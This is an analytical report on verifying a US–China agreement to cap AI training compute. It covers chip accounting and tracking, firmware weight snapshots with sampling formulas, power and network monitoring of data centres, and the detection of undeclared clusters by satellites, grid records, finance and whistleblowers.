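One per cent of 31 million is 310,000 chips, which in 90 days could supply nearly ten times the compute the ceiling allows. To rule out a single run above the ceiling, the accounts could be missing at most 32,000 chips (0.1%) if the run takes 90 days, or 8,000 (0.03%) if it takes a year. Training in a lower-precision number format would halve both limits.

In practice, the countries would be auditing each other, and the same percentage gap in their accounts would represent a different number of chips in each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Out of 31 million H100-equivalents, that is about 22 million for the United States and 3 million for China. A 1% gap in China would be about 31,000 chips, roughly what a three-month run at the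 ceiling takes. In the United States it would be over 220,000, enough for a run at seven times the ceiling. If both countries kept equally accurate accounts, China would have more to worry about, and its negotiators could reasonably ask the United States to keep more accurate ones.

The allowance also shrinks every year as a share of the total stock of computing power. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Unless the parties raise the ceiling as the stock grows, 32,000 chips will soon be a few hundredths of one per cent of it.

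Most of a 1% gap would probably come from clerical errors and broken chips in storage. The verifier cannot distinguish these from a working cluster using the accounts alone, so it learns the most that B could be hiding but very little about whether B is hiding anything.

### How chips could leave the books

Baker's scheme lists the ways a state could get chips to an undeclared site and matches each with ways to detect it. A factory might declare all its machines but understate their output. To detect this, Baker suggests instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on the materials the factory buys, and monitors at the exits like those outside the missile plants. The factory might also have undeclared machines, so inspectors would search it and compare the building with its plans. To find a secret factory, the verifier would have to rely on satellites, the sales records of companies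 that supply chip factories, and challenge inspections.

Chips that the factory has declared can still disappear. Someone could remove them from a data centre or a lorry, or falsely report that they had been melted down. Cameras would cover sites and journeys, and inspectors would ask to see chips chosen at random by serial number. An owner could reply that those chips had left the day before, so Baker suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum time before sending them on. Inspectors would watch chips being destroyed, or the owner would have to store them until they were obsolete.

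Chips that these checks miss still have to run somewhere. Their owner could put them in an undeclared data centre or hide them in a declared one, by mixing them with the listed chips, putting them in a concealed room, or moving them from room to room ahead of the inspectors. Baker proposes counting the chips in server rooms, checking the building against its plans and watching the exits during a visit.

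Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a large secret stock of chips and tentatively considers the system highly reliable. It also looks affordable. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while Baker cites estimates of between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, most of them presumably without cutting-edge AI chips. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, interruptions to data centres would cost 0.006% of world output, compared with perhaps 0.002% for nuclear inspections.

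The five layers are not fully independent, because three of them require access to B's chip factory. If B keeps foreigners out, the verifier loses the instruments, the search and the exit monitors together, and has only the suppliers' records and whatever turns up later at data centres. The scheme also depends on the verifier knowing how many chips there were at the start.

### Chips that nobody tracked

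If tracking had begun in mid-2026, all 31 million H100-equivalents would have predated it, and the verifier would have had only the owners' declarations and the sellers' old invoices to rely on. Fortunately, Epoch AI calculates that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the total. The five big owners should also be able to account for their chips. The other 29%, about 9 million H100-equivalents, belongs to a range of owners from smaller cloud companies to research institutes. If the verifier failed to trace even 1% of those, it would be missing 90,000, almost enough for three forbidden runs at once.

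Old chips eventually fail. Epoch AI assumes that an Nvidia chip probably lasts three to six years, and it does not subtract retired chips from its totals. An owner who says that 5,000 chips from 2022 have failed may well be telling the truth, but if they were scrapped before the agreement, inspectors will have nothing to examine. This problem would fade in the early 2030s as the last untracked chips failed. Until then, a working H100 can do as many operations a day as when it was new, even as it becomes a smaller share of the world's stock.

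Production inside China is the next gap. The only figure to hand for Huawei, the main Chinese designer, is from Voronoi's infographic *Ranked*, which gives 132,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025. If Epoch AI's usual margin of a factor of 1.5 either way applies, the true number could be between 88,000 and 198,000. That range spans 110,000 H100-equivalents in one quarter, more than three times what a secret run needs, so an outside estimate can't replace access to the factories.

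Foreign toolmakers such as ASML in the Netherlands know which machines they have sold to Chinese factories, which gives outsiders some idea of how many chips those factories could make. Outsiders may lose this source of information. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three bills on chip exports to China to the annual defence bill. One of them, the Match Act, would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China and require American permission to service restricted machines. The bill is meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking, but if it also drives China to build its own tools, fewer foreigners will be able to say how many chips China makes.

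Resale also makes chips harder to track. The maker knows its first customer, but a chip may then pass through several brokers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shell companies that import chips legally into a third country, relabel them for China and disappear. Worldwide accounts would then show that chips were missing but not which state had them, and Baker acknowledges that an agreement among more than two parties has to settle this. The drafters could make each seller answerable for a chip until the buyer declares that it has arrived.

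### Checking where a chip is

Some chips can now help prove where they are. In the method that Transformer describes, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Neither the signal nor the reply can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

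A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. No reply could mean that the chip is broken, switched off or in a secret cluster with no outside connection. The test can therefore confirm that a listed chip is roughly where its owner says it is, but it cannot find a missing chip or show what a chip is computing.

Nvidia has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, for locating its chips. Before the tool's release, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as optional software that customers would install themselves, and that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI would have to use it so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also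 check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties.

The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about half of one per cent of the AI chips in the world's data centres. That share is based on an Epoch AI figure of about 20 million chips in the summer of 2026, which Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*.

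American law may soon require more. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted signals from a trusted server, periodic on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that keep control of the chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. It is another of the three bills that congressional leaders agreed to put in the defence package. When Eastland reported this, they had not yet released the package's final text, and Congress still had to pass the package.

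The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location features would give attackers a new way into the chips. Before Nvidia's own announcement, it and other companies had also argued that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. The most important objection for an agreement between states comes from China, whose cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether such features could give the United States a back door into Chinese systems. Nvidia denies this, but China could hardly rely on an American company's servers to verify an agreement with the United States, and would presumably want servers under joint or international control.

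The Act also covers only exports. Nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, and the Act would not help China count it. A mutual agreement would have to apply the same checks to chips in Virginia and Texas, and to chips from Google and Huawei.

### When the figures disagree

In accounts of this size, figures will often disagree, usually because of mistakes. Suppose state B from the earlier example bought 50,000 H100s and declared 40,000. The missing 10,000 would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the verifier would have a few months to resolve the discrepancy. If 32,000 were missing, it would have to do so within 90 days.

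The verifier would start by telling B which records disagree and asking for a reply within perhaps two weeks. This need not be an accusation. Baker notes that the treaties creating regional nuclear-weapon-free zones already provide for requests for clarification after odd findings.

B might then correct its declaration, replying that 6,000 of the chips are in a warehouse at a port, that it sold 3,000 abroad and that 1,000 failed, and attaching the serial numbers. The agreement should let B correct honest errors without penalty, since otherwise it would have a reason to defend them. But the verifier should keep the earlier versions, because if B only ever finds extra chips after somebody asks about them, that is evidence that the errors are not honest.

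Inspectors then go to the port and compare the chips with the serial numbers. The verifier asks the buyer's country whether the 3,000 arrived, and B produces the dead chips or a record of their destruction. If B refuses access, the verifier can report the refusal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

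Finally, the verifier issues a finding. This is awkward if B explains 8,000 of the missing chips and nobody can trace the other 2,000. Those 2,000 are too few to reach the ceiling within a year, so accusing B of cheating over them would be excessive. But the verifier should carry them forward in B's accounts as unexplained, because four gaps of that size would add up to the 8,000 chips that a one-year run needs.

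## How much can a verifier prove at declared sites by its own means?

Once the verifier has confirmed that the chips on B's list are where B says they are, it still has to find out what they have been computing. Shavit proposes doing this with a combination of snapshots, training records and random inspections.

### From snapshot to inspection

A large model's weights do not fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a share of them and updates it at every step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts training at random moments, perhaps once every ten days, and copies the weights in memory to the owner's storage. The moments are random because an owner who knew them in advance could swap in harmless weights. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce, and stores it on the chip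 or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The verifier never receives the weights, but it can use the hash to tell if the owner later presents different ones.

A snapshot is a list of millions of numbers that doesn't show which training run produced them. The developer therefore keeps a transcript of every run, containing the settings, the training data in order of use, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Anyone who repeated the run from the transcript should get roughly the numbers in the snapshot. Repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original run, so the verifier re-runs a few stretches between saved copies and checks that the results come close to the developer's. They won't match exactly, because small variations in hardware make even faithful repetitions diverge. Shavit adapts this from "proof of learning", a method other researchers devised to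 establish who had trained a model.

The re-running would take place on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides accept and that has no outside connection. The developer would at first report only hashes of the transcript, then bring the data itself into the cluster for the test. The verifier would learn whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run broke the rules, but would not see the data or the weights.

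Inspectors then match the records to physical chips. For each chip in the sample, they check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering with the logging. If B does not want foreign inspectors in its data centres, it can send the chips to a neutral site.

### How many chips must inspectors check?

One snapshot from late in a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so the sample only has to include one chip that saved such a snapshot. Shavit gives the number of chips to inspect as:

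*s ≥ (log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))) × (Tₘ / T)*

- *s* is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- *p* is the chance of detection that the verifier wants.
- *H* is the size of run, in FLOP, above which the rule applies.
- *a* is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day.
- *T* is the length of the run in days.
- *C* is the number of chips the owner has.
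- *f* is the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day.
- *Tₘ* is the length of the monitoring period in days.
- *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

Take an owner with 10 million H100s and a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, each chip saves 0.1 snapshots a day, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of detection. At full speed an H100 does 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run needs about 49,000 chips, or 0.49% of the stock. A chip has a 95% chance of saving at least one snapshot in 30 days. A chip drawn at random will therefore hold evidence with a probability of about 0.466%, which gives:

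*s ≥ log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.00466) ≈ 494*

That is about 500 chips a month, or 6,000 a year. Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so six inspectors might be enough.

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of the chip stock that a run uses, so small runs take a very large number of checks to catch. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, inspectors would have to make 2.4 million checks a year on the same stock of 10 million chips. An owner gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because the verifier then has more periods in which to select one of them. Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so Shavit suggests that an international verifier treat all the world's chips as one stock.

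The guarantee also covers only runs of at least twice the limit, *H*. A snapshot from the first *H* FLOP doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. To catch a run that ends at the ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, the verifier has to set *H* at 5 × 10^25. With the other values unchanged and a world stock of 31 million H100-equivalents, the formula then gives about 3,900 chips a month, or 47,000 a year. That would still take only about 50 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

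These figures apply only to chips that the verifier knows about. If B keeps 32,000 chips at an undeclared site, a random sample from B's list cannot include any of them, however large the sample. Some known chips would also go unmonitored, because many do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for firmware to recognise training. Until someone found a way, some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that B let the verifier monitor.

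### Six layers

Shavit's design depends heavily on the firmware. If B could make its chips log false snapshots without leaving a trace, it could supply records to match them and the inspectors would find nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which, if fully developed, should be able to verify an agreement on its own.

| Layer | What exists | Main gap | What it could catch if others failed |
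|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Early versions from Nvidia, Google, Huawei and others, some only announced | Chips that can resist a state | Forbidden code or data in work whose power use looks normal |
| Network taps, which record the data passing between chips | Designs | Hardware for the fastest links, and a way to match traffic to declared work | Undeclared work on chips that log false snapshots |
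| Analogue sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-running | Sensors and small tests | Trusted clusters, and re-running that resists faked records | More computation than the declared work needs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Precedents in other fields | Protection for staff against their own state | Orders to tamper with chips or devices |
| Interviews with staff | Precedents in other agreements | Practised liars may go undetected | Accounts that contradict the records |
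| National intelligence | Agencies with decades of practice | Other states cannot easily check the findings | Violations after inspectors have lost access |

The first five layers are the verifier's own means. Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, which seems right for technical faults, since a flaw in a chip's firmware does not affect a power meter. The claim is less convincing for political failures, because most of what the first five layers involve requires B's cooperation, and the verifier would lose nearly all of it at once if B expelled the inspectors, as Iran has largely done.

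The layers also make each other harder to defeat. Tampering with thousands of chips takes engineers, and some of them might reveal it. The published credits for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list between 287 and 1,254 contributors each. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) emphasise in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors can sometimes make up for missing technology with more access. One of their more promising ideas is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast links within the group and only slow ones to everything else. The slow links would be fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the updates that chips exchange throughout a large training run. Inspectors would then have to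 check cabling, which is much easier than checking computation. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. They also warn that developers are getting better at training across scattered sites, which would presumably make such limits less effective over time.

### What researchers have built and tested

Attestation is the most commercially developed method. A chip that supports it can sign a statement identifying the software it is running. "Confidential computing" builds on this by keeping data encrypted except inside a program that all parties have approved. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, to run safety tests on a model confidentially. Both sides took part willingly. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break current versions of the technology.

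Researchers have made much less progress on re-running. They have published ways to fake records that pass the original proof-of-learning test, and Baker and colleagues still list detecting such fakes as an open problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates the feasibility of many such methods, puts cryptographic proof of training among those that require research and development. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order". A state is also harder to stop than the forger proof of learning was designed for, because it has the true record to work from and may be willing to use more computing power on the fake than on the run itself. It helps the verifier that the developer has to commit to a record before knowing which tests the verifier will use.

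*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for networks. A device would sit where a data centre's network meets the outside world and hash everything that passes, while B would store the traffic. The verifier would later pick hashes at random, and B would have to produce the original data in a secure facility and show that its declared work accounts for it. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Optical splitters would let B see exactly what the verifier receives, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor.

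Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving over the network. Someone could still train a forbidden model inside and carry it out on a disk, so the site would also need guards and cameras. Taps on the links between individual chips would reveal much more, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest kind would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

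Most of the experiments in 2026 have studied electricity use. Training alternates between calculating and updating the weights, which leaves a pattern in the power a chip draws. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the readings of power, temperature and memory use that Nvidia chips already produce. On nine types of chip, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises when the classifier had no examples of them to learn from. The readings could help a cloud company check on its customers. But an owner who controls the software could falsify them, and Rahman and Tajdari assume special hardware that prevents this.

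A verifier can avoid that problem by using its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200, the successor to the H100. Their classifier needed five seconds of current measurements to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having seen examples of them. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. Detection rose to at least 98% when they added a rule that looks for a trace that weight updates leave in the current. However, they added the rule after finding the weakness, and a state would not reveal its disguise to a verifier in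 advance.

One probe per chip means millions of probes, so a power meter for the whole building would be far more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of observations. The strongest disguise in the paper hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day 13% of the disguised runs escaped detection. In small-scale trials, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93% to 267%. These figures are encouraging for a cheap instrument, but they come from simulated power data in which a single job takes 90% of the computing power. A run on a tenth of the chips would leave a much fainter pattern, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

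### Training mixed with inference

Real data centres often do both training and inference, and B could switch chips between them within seconds. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a monitor could detect such switches on one H200 running a very small model. He recorded the chip's current during its declared work and fitted the monitor to flag anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

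One false alarm is not enough to establish a rate, but if it were typical, a site with 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,000 an hour. The verifier could perhaps ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips raise alarms together, as they probably would during a large training run. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a real cluster.

The original recording is another weakness, because the verifier makes it on B's chips. If B secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may classify training as normal and fail to flag it later. The verifier can test the monitor with work it knows to be training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted recording.

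A more basic limitation of all these sensor tests is that they are designed to detect whether a chip is training, whereas the agreement between A and B allows training up to 10^26 FLOP. Detecting training would be useful at a site that B has declared for inference only, but at a site where B may train, the verifier has to know how much of the computation went into each model.

Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier work this out by adding up the computation in B's declared work and comparing the total with what the chips' power use implies. At 40% use, 1% of a year's work on OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents is about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the ceiling. A verifier whose measurements are 99% accurate could therefore miss two forbidden runs a year at the largest developers.

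### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the computation can go into producing the answers, which is the same operation as inference. The agreement has to state whether this computation counts toward the limit. Suppose B trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, three-quarters of it on producing answers. If only the computation that adjusts the weights counts, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the run is legal. If producing the answers counts too, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and B has broken the agreement. The drafters should probably count it, because otherwise developers could shift more of their training into the exempt part.

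Training compute is harder to measure if it includes the chips that produce answers during reinforcement learning. These chips may be in a different building from those that adjust the weights, and their power use would look much like that of chips serving customers. The experiments show little about how well sensors would work in this case. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every five-second recording of training contained at least one weight update, but in reinforcement learning a chip may produce answers for much longer than that between updates. Kimpson likewise counted a recording as training only if it contained a complete update.

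Shavit's design faces a different difficulty with reinforcement learning. To make faking harder, he suggests that developers commit to their training data by logging a hash of it before a run begins. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the data during the run, and he notes that it is not obvious how to commit to it in advance. The developer could save the model's answers and hash them in batches during the run, which would at least fix their order. The verifier would also have to check that the model really produced those answers, which is harder because small differences between machines can change what a model writes. Baker and colleagues outline ways to make such outputs repeatable.

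Weight snapshots have one advantage over power meters here. A chip that produces answers also has to hold the model's weights, so a snapshot from it could show that the model was still in training.

### When the monitored party holds the chips

Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation and protected firmware. He relies on inspectors to notice afterwards, because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide. Detection is plausible for known attacks but remains unproven against a state that can practise on thousands of its own chips before tampering with one that inspectors might sample.

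The record of secure hardware is not reassuring. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's secure hardware technologies. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but others cannot be fixed once the chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would also hold chips designed by its own companies. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concludes that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

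Separate devices are more promising because they can be simple, both sides can examine the design, and inspectors can add them to existing chips. But they would sit in B's building for months at a time. In Kimpson's experiment, the operator could not touch the probe and did not adapt its disguises to the detector. A state would presumably try to do both. The verifier would need seals, cameras and frequent visits to protect its equipment, and B would want proof that the equipment was not being used for spying.

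Baker and colleagues conclude that states could probably get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially, but that interviews and whistleblower programmes could provide some assurance with little preparation. If A and B signed their agreement now, inspectors could count the 20,000 H100s at B's declared site, restrict the cabling and read the electricity meter. They would still have to work out how many FLOP went into any one model mostly from B's records and what its engineers were willing to tell them.

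## Who can find a data centre that was never declared?

Meters, network taps and weight snapshots are useless at a site the verifier does not know about. Suppose state B has put 100,000 H100-equivalents in a building it did not declare. At the rate assumed earlier, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. B could also use a third as many chips for three months, but we start with the larger cluster because researchers have worked out what it would need.

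### What the cluster gives away

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the electricity use of 100,000 H100s at about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and 150 to 200 megawatts with their servers and network switches. Newer chips do more computing per watt. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a little over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents, or 0.7 kilowatts each, so B might need only 70 megawatts. According to the article, 10 gigawatts is twice the consumption of New York City, so B's site would use between 1% and 4% as much as the city.

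Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, which has to be removed from the building. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules, so cooling towers that removed 150 megawatts of heat would evaporate about 5,400 tonnes of water a day. B could use fans and dry radiators instead, but these take up more space outdoors.

Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how detection weakens as sites shrink, gives a building area of roughly 2,000 square metres for 10,000 H100-equivalents. Ten times as many would need a building the size of about three football pitches, plus the cooling plant and a substation. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that sites take between just over one year and about 3.6 years from the start of work to operation. Those sites are mostly larger than B's, which might be built faster.

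Earlier replacement estimates imply a price of about $30,000 per H100, so the chips would cost about $3 billion. TechSpot cites an estimate of $18 billion to build a 691-megawatt Meta site in Ohio. At the same cost per megawatt, B's 150-megawatt site would cost $3.9 billion, though some of that may be for computing equipment. B would also have to buy transformers, cooling machinery and switches. Teague and colleagues cite a reference design with 292 switches for 8,192 chips, and at that ratio B would need about 3,500 switches.

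B also needs people on site. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about 47 times a day. Software can deal with some of these interruptions, but Teague and colleagues note that many common faults need a technician to unplug a part or clean a fibre by hand. So B would need technicians working in shifts around the clock, as well as researchers to run the training and builders, who would remember where they had worked.

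Many lawful sites share some of these signs. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories all draw a lot of power day and night. A patient observer can identify a smelter by checking that ore goes in and metal comes out. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to distinguish from B's site, because they are also halls full of computers that take in electricity and send out data. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts and a maximum of about 500.

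The resemblance grows as the site shrinks. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten, except that its first row extends their figures upwards.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Smelter, large cryptocurrency mine |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Paper mill, big hospital campus |
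| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hotel, supermarket, office block |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building |

### Ten methods, of which five search

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, compiled the list that much of the later work starts from. It has ten methods in three groups:

- Without the suspected state's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
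- With its consent: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- With rules for the hardware: chips that report their location, and chips that report forbidden uses.

Only the first five can find a data centre that B has not declared. Factory inspections and location tracking make it harder to supply one with chips, and an inspection of a developer might happen to turn up an invoice that points to one. But inspectors cannot search a data centre until they know where it is.

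The list needs three corrections. Wasil and colleagues call the first five methods "national technical means", using the term more broadly than the treaties do, but a verifier could use several of these methods itself. The list also omits intercepted communications, which later lists include. Wasil and colleagues also say little about the size of the data centre, although a method that finds a 100-megawatt site may be useless for finding a 1-megawatt one.

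### Pictures and heat

Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission, and a verifier can buy images that show objects less than a metre across. The best evidence on how well these images reveal data centres is rather thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They warn that this is a single analysis, that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have undisclosed abilities. Also, nobody was trying to hide the sites in the sample.

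Analysts can identify a data centre by its cooling equipment. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of tall cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore odd. B's building, at about 20,000 square metres, is just inside the larger group, so a cooling tower there is unremarkable, and an analyst would have to notice that the building has far more of them than normal.

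Infrared images are probably less promising than Wasil and colleagues suggest. They consider these images particularly useful because a chip's heat is hard to mask. The thermal images from Landsat-8, a public American satellite, have a resolution of 100 metres, so B's whole building would cover about two pixels, and clouds often block the view. HotSat-2, a newer commercial satellite, resolves 3.5 metres by day and night. An image that sharp would be useful if it showed that a supposedly empty warehouse was hot, but it could not show whether the heat came from chips or furnaces. It would show much less if the heat were released underground or into a large body of water.

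National agencies have sharper pictures and can photograph the same place as often as they like, but the verifier has the advantage that it can show commercial images to anyone.

### Electricity records

A grid operator's records would immediately show a steady load of 70 to 150 megawatts, but they are hard to get. Koopmanschap and Barten classify power monitoring as a method that needs the utility's cooperation, and in B the state may own the utility. Without cooperation, a foreign agency would have to steal the data. The agreement should therefore give the verifier a right to see B's grid records, which is less intrusive than a right to enter every large building.

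With the records, analysts could manage a search for large sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, probably an undercount because it misses many Chinese and private company sites. Even with factories and cryptocurrency mines added, analysts could check the sites in B one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other customers each use about that much power.

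B could falsify the records or generate its own power. Falsified records have to match fuel use and the output of power stations. In a loosely similar case, economic researchers have used electricity consumption to question China's reported growth. A private power station does not appear in the grid's records, but it needs turbines and fuel, and it is easier to spot by satellite than chips are.

### Purchases and payments

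Building a hidden cluster starts with ordering chips. The accounts described earlier would show that chips were missing, and customs and procurement records might show who received them. Exporting countries hold the customs records, manufacturers hold the order books, and banks hold the payment records. The verifier could obtain all of these by agreement from every country except B.

Wasil and colleagues point to the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, in which American officials check buyers of military equipment before and after delivery. They also mention a case from the early 2010s in which a bank's report of a suspicious transaction led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. A $3 billion chip purchase is much bigger, but its size alone would not be suspicious, because companies in the industry openly place such orders. To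 see it as suspicious, banks would have to know that the buyer had no declared site for the chips.

The record of chip smuggling suggests how much these sources miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power and twenty times what a three-month run at the ceiling needs. Indictments and investigative reporting provide public evidence for nearly 300,000, less than half the median, even though the United States was trying to stop the trade.

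The Chinese government may know about these chips, and could declare them if it signed an agreement. If it chose not to, American sales records would be little help in identifying what was missing, and no help with chips that B made at home, bought from a state company and paid for through a state bank. Outsiders could learn about those only from foreign suppliers of materials and machines, or from an inside source.

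### Intercepts and informants

Baker and colleagues include cyber and signals intelligence among the activities of national agencies, and Scher and Thiergart's list also includes them. An agency that reads a contractor's email might learn the address, the purpose and the start date together, which no satellite can provide. Only national agencies can do this, because an international verifier that broke into its members' networks would soon lose those members. Outsiders cannot say how often interception would work against a disciplined project, because agencies do not publish their successes or failures.

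Insiders can provide the same facts, and they can go to a verifier as well as to a foreign agency. According to Baker and colleagues, how well a whistleblower programme works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. If 500 people knew about B's site and each had a 0.2% chance a year of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it that year would be 63%. With 50 people, it would be under 10%. The 0.2% is invented, and B would pick people less likely to talk, but the comparison shows why a secret is easier to keep with a small team and why a cluster with 47 faults a day is hard to hide.

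Wasil and colleagues would encourage insiders to come forward by offering legal protection, rewards, anonymous channels and help across borders. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016 three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement. The model is imperfect because the American government wanted reports about Merrill Lynch, while an engineer who reports B's secret site is exposing B's own government, which can call the report treason and can reach the engineer's family. A reward is worth little to the engineer without a way out of the country, so the agreement would have to name states willing to help informants leave.

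B can also stop its engineers from contacting the verifier. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews to counter this. If inspectors at declared sites speak privately to a random sample of staff every few months, nobody stands out for having done so. These staff don't work at the secret site, but some of them may have trained its technicians or turned down a job there. Inspectors could also ask where former colleagues have gone. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare involve monitoring where AI researchers work, so if forty experienced engineers disappeared from B's companies, that would be a lead. Such monitoring is unpleasant, and most of the people it covered would have done nothing wrong.

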